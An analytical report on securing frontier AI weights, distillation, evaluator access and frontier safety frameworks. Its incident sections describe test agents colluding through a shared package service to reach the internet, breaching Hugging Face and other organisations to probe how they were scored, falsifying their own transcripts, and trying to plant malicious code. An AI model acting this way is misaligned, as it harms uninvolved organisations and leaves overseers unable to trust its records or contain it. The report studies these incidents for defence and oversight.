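The limit has to cover everyone's output combined. RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month, with no more than 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need 83 years to take a 1-terabyte model, but someone who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months, or two months for a tenth of the model. Without a ceiling on total output, that quota would allow far more than 1% of the model to be taken per year.

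Strict output limits are hard to combine with a public service. At 1.6 kilobytes per second, an installation could send out roughly 350 tokens of English text per second, enough for about seven users at 50 tokens per second each. This conflict explains much of what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts. Some considered output limits an extremely useful defence that need not hamper legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups may be right about different uses, since a research server can work under a limit that would shut down a commercial chatbot.

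Output limits also work less well for small models. A model with 120 billion parameters, like gpt-oss-120b, takes up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so an attacker could copy it out through the 1-megabyte-per-second connection in about 17 hours. RAND warns that the approach may fail if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI company decision-makers, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip providers among the participants. The task force aims to let a company activate SL5 within six months of deciding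 it is needed.

Thiergart and colleagues drafted the standard for the task force and published the first version in March 2026. They wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular setting, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what it has to add. For example, a general NIST control calls for organisations to prevent data theft and test whether they can. The overlay adds a physical limit on data leaving the systems that hold the weights.

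The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with state support and up to $1 billion. A company would defend against such an attacker by running its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" within it would hold the models and the few systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and staff would have to carry any transfer above a data limit on encrypted physical media. Traffic between the wider network's sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw.

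Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Even people at the highest level would enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues also consider the danger that an AI model might try to copy itself out of the company. Many of the same barriers would help prevent that, but the draft has no measures specifically for it.

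The draft leaves some questions open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and nobody has a reliable way to screen training data for material planted by a sophisticated attacker. The restriction on transfers could also prevent companies from training one model across several data centres, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates once a day on physical media as a speculative alternative.

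The standard concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A company therefore has to begin before a test reveals a dangerous ability, when it does not yet know whether it will need them.

#### Protecting ideas as well as weights

RAND has since extended its framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack routes and defines five parallel levels of protection. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A rival that stole such techniques could train a comparable model without obtaining the original weights.

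Ideas are harder to guard than weights because an employee can remember an idea and explain it in conversation. Limits on outgoing data do not protect a secret that fits in two sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore emphasise compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need for their work. They accept that strong protection would restrict daily work more for ideas than for weights, and that a company might reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its ideas.

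### How secure the leading developers are

Outsiders can only estimate which level the leading developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said that companies did not state their levels publicly. She guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Her guess is informed, because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to these companies, but it is now more than a year old.

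The evidence from 2026 is less specific. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, a cautious judgement about common practice that does not assess any individual company. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests its members do not believe any leading developer has reached SL5.

In early 2025, Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that none of the companies claimed to be able to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Some said they were working towards that goal, while others did not aim for it. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the 2026 draft standard, but according to its acknowledgements, contributing does not imply endorsement. Their contribution is also not evidence that either company meets the standard.

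A confidential test by an independent team with real access would be better evidence of how well a company protects its weights than the company's own claims or an outsider's guess. The company knows its systems but has commercial reasons to present them favourably, and publishing full details would help attackers. Outsiders are less likely to flatter the company but usually cannot inspect its defences.

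### Can a company withstand a state?

Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that companies cannot protect AI systems from capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but sets out their argument in detail:

1. A state can spend years on an attack, try many routes and needs to succeed only once. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around $1 billion and succeeded against a heavily guarded site.
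2. AI companies are difficult to secure because they depend on complex software, many suppliers and staff who often change employers.
3. Strong security slows research by restricting access and preventing colleagues from sharing ideas.
4. The leading companies are only months apart, so one that slows down alone may lose its lead and its best researchers.
5. A company that tries to stop states may therefore sacrifice the advantage it wants to protect and lose its weights anyway.

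Thiergart also considers the drawbacks serious, although she wants companies to reach SL5. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and she thinks US security clearances take too long for the industry. The strict compartmentalisation common in government programmes would slow research too much, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre in the desert.

RAND's experts were deeply divided about what could stop a state. At the extremes, some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND assumes that the attacker is foreign. A company would be in a much weaker position if its own government wanted the weights and was willing to use state power to get them.

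Brundage replies that a company does not have to protect everything. He doubts that it can keep most of its research ideas secret, but thinks protecting weights is more realistic because they are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. He points out that organisations routinely protect the private keys behind secure internet connections, even though billions of people rely on those keys every day. The aim would be to make stealing a model more expensive than training a similar one.

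The comparison with private keys is encouraging but imperfect. A key is small enough to stay inside a special device, while a large model needs racks of chips, often in several data centres. But a model's size also gives defenders time to respond to a theft, whereas a thief can copy a key almost instantly. The comparison works best for a model that a company uses only internally. The draft standard concentrates on that case, particularly on companies that are close to automating their own AI research. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could serve a model at SL5 at all, and RAND exempts models in production from the complete isolation it recommends at that level.

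Governments could reduce the competitive disadvantage of strong security by spreading its cost across companies. Brundage wants public funding for confidential computing and for openly documented designs of secure interfaces, so that each company doesn't have to develop its own. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Such programmes would weaken the argument that a careful company falls behind, but they would do less to reduce the time researchers lose to restrictions.

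Security at this level would still have value if it no longer preserved a lead. In response to the objection that theft hardly matters if rivals are about to catch up anyway, Thiergart argues that rivals of similar strength have more reason to sabotage each other, for example by corrupting training data or secretly damaging a model. Security can also be useful if it sometimes fails, since an attack that takes a state three years instead of three weeks gives the developer and potential victims more time to prepare.

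### Distillation

Someone who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training a weaker model to give similar answers. Developers regularly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but many forbid competitors to distill them. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack routes.

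The weaker model can learn from the stronger model's written reasoning as well as its answers, because the reasoning shows how to approach a problem. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts, giving it feedback to learn from, or generate thousands of practice tasks.

A limit on outgoing data offers little protection. If 16 million answers averaged 4 kilobytes each, or nearly 700 words, they would total 64 gigabytes. Even the 1-megabyte-per-second connection in the earlier example could carry them all in less than 18 hours. They would also look like ordinary use, because the service is meant to send out answers.

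Distillation still does not fully replace theft. The copier learns only from the answers to its own questions, and needs its own base model and computing power. Brundage notes that DeepSeek's R1, which some people suspected drew on OpenAI's o1, scored below OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks. Filters may also keep the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the answers. They are less likely to stop someone from copying programming and planning skills, because a developer can ask for help with such tasks without mentioning an attack. Those skills are also useful for hacking, as the gpt-oss tests showed.

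#### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
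| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Working as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies used resellers that spread their requests over large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic used internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data to attribute the campaigns to the companies, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

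None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies earlier that month, in a memo to a US congressional committee, and that DeepSeek had not commented on that either.

Other people criticised Anthropic for complaining about a practice that resembled its own. Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’* quotes Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, accusing Anthropic of stealing training data on a massive scale. This objection is about fairness and has little bearing on the security question of whether dangerous abilities spread to models that the original developer cannot control.

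The dispute grew in July 2026, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot AI of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the accusation and said that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's own technical innovations. In September, after several US agencies had issued a joint advisory, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Both rejections came from the Chinese government, and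 neither is an account by the companies of what they did.

Anthropic's post gives a detailed account of who sent the requests, but it summarises the evidence without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic also competes with the accused firms and uses the case to argue for chip export controls that it already supported. The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved. Fine-tuning can achieve a lot with little data, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might have helped, but measuring their effect would require a comparison with the same model trained without them. This uncertainty matters most for Kimi K3, because a company can query Claude improperly and still develop most of its model's ability through its own work.

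#### Countermeasures

Distillation is easier to recognise across many accounts than in one. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. RAND therefore recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users and limiting how fast each account can send requests. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that send many variations of the same prompt, and for requests designed to make Claude write out its reasoning. It also shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers, since a customer it bans may move to another service that offers the model.

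Stricter identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says distillers exploited most often. The checks also burden honest students and researchers, and a reseller with real customers can hide distillation among those customers' requests.

Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. At SL4, RAND suggests making small random changes to a model's output. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful to distillers without making them worse for customers. Brundage thinks it is difficult to defend against distillation without making the product less useful, because a clear, correct and well-explained answer helps both paying customers and models trained on it.

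## Security risks created by testing

A developer protects private weights best by giving very few people access to the model, but outside testers can't judge a model properly with only limited access. Each kind of access that makes a test more thorough also increases what a thief could steal or a careless tester could expose. Tests can also cause harm directly. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and in 2026 several models under test broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests.

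### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels that would make the term more concrete. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

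| Level | What testers can do | What this helps them find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read answers and written reasoning, switch off filters, use a version without refusals | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses | A model that will help a dishonest tester with an attack |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model on their own data, see the probability of each possible answer, see how filters respond | Abilities that prompts miss, and more exact scores | Clues to the model's size and design, and ways around its safeguards |
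| AL3 (white-box) | See and change the model's internal calculations, examine its filters directly | Hidden behaviour and deliberate underperformance | Possibly enough detail to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights |

Extra access, such as the probabilities available at AL2, improves a test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. A tester who sees only the replies has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing that answer in 50 attempts, while one who also sees the probabilities can read the 2% figure from a single request. But researchers have used the same kind of data to work out details of a model's architecture that its developer kept secret.

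Developers would also share more information at the higher levels. Testers at AL1 would learn which dangerous topics the training data covered and which safeguards the model has. At AL3, they would receive a detailed breakdown of the data and the full reports of the developer's own tests. This information would help them find gaps in the developer's tests, but attackers could use a leaked report to identify weak safeguards. Testers who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass technical knowledge from one to another.

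Testers would have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. In practice, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because probabilities give more exact results from fewer requests. Testers still need time to use the additional access.

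Testers can have deep access without receiving a copy of the weights. They can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, or visit the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies and think existing safeguards can deal with most of its risks. They base this judgement on public information and practice in other industries, and did not test the safeguards. They found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

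Apollo Research (2026) warns that without more access to models, governments and outside testers may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people can keep control of them. The argument is reasonable, since evidence from open-weight models shows that tampering reveals abilities that prompts miss. But Apollo Research conducts such evaluations, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

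### How access goes wrong

Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence and security research institute RUSI, cites this as an example of accidental exposure.

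The study draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 contributors included AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The study covers only closed models, and only evaluations by companies and independent researchers, not by regulators or police.

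Its main product is a matrix rating how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and a low rating means it contributes little or only indirectly. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
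| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts might distill the model or find a jailbreak. Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses that copy. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test make every other risk worse. Hurel and colleagues want AI evaluators to learn from cybersecurity specialists, who have dealt with these problems for decades.

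They also found weaknesses in how developers arrange access. No international standard existed when they wrote. Developers arranged access case by case, with inconsistent security requirements, and people used different terms for the same access. Even a shared term can cause confusion. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but add the weights themselves, which the original list does not include. A developer that agreed to "AL3" without settling which definition applied might promise much more access than it intended.

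Their proposals include common definitions, shared security practices and regular revision of the matrix as evidence accumulates. For each risk, they list technical, procedural and contractual controls:

- **Theft:** Testers examine the weights only in a protected environment that does not let them export files, and the developer logs and reviews each session.
- **Accidental exposure:** Testers receive security training, and contracts require them to report incidents.
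- **Stolen passwords:** Testers log in with hardware security keys, and the developer assesses their security before granting access.
- **Leftover access:** Accounts expire automatically, and both sides follow a checklist when the test ends.

The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, and the developer and the testing organisation share most of the others. A small testing organisation can therefore rely on the developer's systems for much of the protection, but it still has to look after its own staff, passwords and test records.

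The ratings are expert opinions, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and many of their examples come from ordinary business software instead of model evaluations. Google supported the study, and RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists members from METR and AVERI, which work on evaluating and auditing AI models. Developers and evaluators therefore both had an interest in the result. This may have kept it balanced, but the study still lacks data on real incidents.

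The study also focuses on people who misuse or mishandle access and leaves out models that misbehave on their own. It appeared in May 2026, two months before models under test at OpenAI attacked another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw to retrieve a flag. The models ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for most of the Hugging Face incident.

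OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they all shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents misused this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that some agents recognised the activity as wrong and declined to join.

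#### The harm

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected, but an agent with administrator rights inside a developer's network is the kind of intruder that weight security is supposed to stop.

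Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After an internal alert, OpenAI began investigating on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

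OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff rebuilt the package service after the agents' activity caused it to fail, then allowed the tests to resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs like these.

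#### Why the agents did it

The test itself was part of the cause. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. METR explains that some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. An agent with an impossible task could succeed only by cheating, and the research model rarely gave up.

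METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), described the attack as a search for the test's answers, but according to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. They believed the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

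The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a serious problem for testers, who depend on transcripts to learn what a model did and whether it solved a task honestly.

METR's report is the best outside evidence about the breach, but its independence had limits. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that wanting to encourage future cooperation influenced some of its drafting choices.

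Investigating an incident can require as much access as testing a model. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and delayed some training. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task appears broken or impossible.

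Monitoring seems especially useful because, unlike a filter, it does not have to lower the model's score. A monitor can let the model work and alert staff only when the model leaves the test environment. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from this incident. Monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing.

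### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that six of 141,006 evaluation runs involved unauthorised access to outside organisations. Four of the six affected the same organisation.

Anthropic had been testing Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model on capture-the-flag challenges run with Irregular, the security company that later tested GLM-5.2. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

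Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, suspended all cyber evaluations that day and notified the organisations on July 27. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

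Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure does not measure how often a model with internet access attacks outsiders, because many of the runs may have had no access. Cases this rare are hard to find afterwards. Anthropic identified the April incident about three months later, only after another company's announcement prompted it to search.

AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem within days. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. Some agents went beyond the limits of the task, although no technical barrier failed. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried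 to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe. AISI declared a security incident, contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and began an investigation. The activity lasted from July 25 to 28, so detection was slower than containment. It began four days after OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face breach.

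### Should cyber tests have internet access?

After these incidents, some security specialists proposed giving test environments controlled internet access instead of sealing them more tightly. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) describes this as a reversal of security researchers' long-standing practice of isolating dangerous software in a "sandbox", a closed environment where it cannot damage other systems.

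Supporters of internet access want tests to be realistic. Real attackers can search the internet and download tools, so a sealed test may underestimate what they could do with a model. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers have to match the real threat as closely as possible. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, says models are already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intended it.

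Irregular has a commercial interest in this debate. It sells evaluations to AI companies, and TNW reports that its misconfigurations let models reach the internet. Rules requiring complete isolation could limit the tests it offers and make those mistakes look worse. This does not refute Lahav's argument, but evidence from organisations without that interest should carry more weight.

The case against access is that outsiders bear the risk without having agreed to it. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered gained nothing from the tests, and most could not defend themselves because they had not noticed the intrusion. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelOne, another security company, told TNW there may be more victims nobody knows about. One AI company seemed to give this danger little thought. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that when he mentioned the cost of buying unpublished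 software flaws for a harder test, the company suggested its model could look for new ones on the open internet.

Controlled access may also be harder to enforce than it sounds. Agents used OpenAI's package service, a narrow connection with a limited purpose, to gain general internet access. AISI's experience suggests that instructions alone are not enough either, since agents went beyond their task in about 8% of runs.

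Testers can make a sealed environment more realistic without involving outsiders, for example by adding stored copies of useful web pages and simulated companies to attack. This would miss some of what an attacker could do on the real internet, so results would still understate the risk. To test what they can't simulate, testers could use live systems whose owners have agreed to take part, with staff ready to stop the test. The incidents so far support making isolation and live monitoring standard. They provide no evidence that open internet access improved a measurement enough to justify the danger to people outside the test.

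Better isolation would not solve the problem permanently. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than the people building the box. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training because a model could cause harm before its release. OpenAI's experience supports testing that early, since agents first exchanged messages during a training run in May. But earlier testing would give outsiders access for longer, and to models whose behaviour the developer understands less well.

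Testers of an open-weight model need no access from the developer, so they have nothing secret to leak. Their tests can still harm outsiders, and anyone who tests the model can create that risk. OpenAI expects open models to soon reach abilities comparable to those shown in the Hugging Face breach. Any university or small company could then run a hacking test on one, probably with far less monitoring than OpenAI or AISI can provide.

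## Rules that tie protection to test results

Developers and testers have mostly decided for themselves how closely to guard a model with dangerous abilities. Company policies and a few laws now tie that decision to test results. They require a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold (a level of measured ability, such as OpenAI's High level in biology) to have certain protections in place before continuing to develop, use or release the model.

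*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power to describe what a complete rule would contain. Under such a rule, the developer states the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then sets one threshold for the model's ability and another for the strength of the protection, and explains why that protection would keep the harm within the accepted level. If it cannot provide the protection, it pauses.

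Such a rule improves security only if four premises hold:

1. Testers can measure whether a model has crossed the threshold.
2. The test comes early enough for the developer to act on the result.
3. The protection is strong enough for the likely attackers.
4. Somebody without a stake in the release checks that the developer followed the rule.

### Measuring the threshold

Thresholds usually describe harm in the real world, while tests measure performance on substitute tasks, and failure on a test never proves that a model lacks an ability. A rule therefore has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. A lenient rule requires protection once tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, while a strict rule requires it unless tests show that the model has not.

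Suppose the threshold is a 30% success rate on hacking tasks, and the developer wants 95% confidence. With a test of 100 tasks, the lenient rule requires protection only if the model solves at least 38, while the strict rule requires it from 24. With 1,000 tasks, the cutoffs are 325 and 277, both closer to 30%. A developer under the lenient rule can therefore delay expensive protection by using a small test. Under the strict rule, a small test requires protection sooner, so the developer has a reason to test more thoroughly.

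These figures account only for chance. Poor elicitation lowers the score under both rules, and a developer can account for it only by adding a safety margin, whose size is largely a matter of judgement.

### Timing, strength and checks

Many rules require testing before release, but a model can cause harm earlier. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on an unreleased research model. A thief could also take a model's weights before anyone has finished testing it. Regular tests during training would reduce both risks. Protection against a capable state takes years to build, so a developer also needs to forecast when a model will reach the next threshold.

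The required protection also has to suit how the developer distributes the model. Filters and secure storage are no use once the weights are public, and safeguards built into the weights do not yet withstand determined retraining. A rule that demands effective safeguards above a threshold therefore comes close to banning developers from publishing the weights of any model that crosses it.

The premise about checking is often the weakest because the company that wants to release a model usually writes the rule, runs the test and interprets the result. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had promised in its own policy to share those results. A draft of the policy included specific capability thresholds, but xAI left them out of the final version.

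### Anthropic's precaution and its later policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grades protection in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the level's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. The new protections included filters against requests about such weapons and limits on outgoing data from the systems that held the model's weights.

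This was the strict rule in practice, and it worked partly because Anthropic had already prepared the protections. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic lost some money and convenience, and its customers had some requests wrongly blocked. Releasing a model above the threshold without those protections could have given someone real help with a weapon. Anthropic could also relax the filters later if better tests showed that the model was safe, whereas a company that had published the weights could not have added filters afterward.

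In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this change resembles the argument from marginal risk. If one company pauses while an equally capable and less careful rival continues, the dangerous model gets built anyway, and the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops. The condition causes a problem when several companies adopt it. If two companies are three months apart and each counts six months as a significant lead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models become, because the first company's lead is too short and the second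 has none. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies were already measuring risk relative to competitors before Anthropic's change, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a newly launched model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The model's system card describes the decision as a precaution.

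In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1, it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full hacking abilities.

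OpenAI's rule allowed the release of a Critical model because it requires safeguards but sets no upper limit on ability. This can be reasonable for a closed model if the safeguards work. But the safeguards all depend on OpenAI keeping control of the weights, so anyone who stole them could use the model for everything the safeguards block in the public version.

The July incident also suggests that OpenAI had set the threshold for protection during development too high. No OpenAI model had a Critical rating when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so the 2025 framework did not yet require the development safeguards that might have stopped them. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the breach starts at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much lower threshold.

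### How specific the company policies are

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Twelve had done so by the time of Stelling and colleagues' study. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One or two people made the first assessment, and other researchers checked it for consistency. The table leaves out risk identification, one of the four areas.

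| Company | Overall | Setting and measuring thresholds | Protections and monitoring | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
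| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, having come from industries with decades of experience. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor has already committed to.

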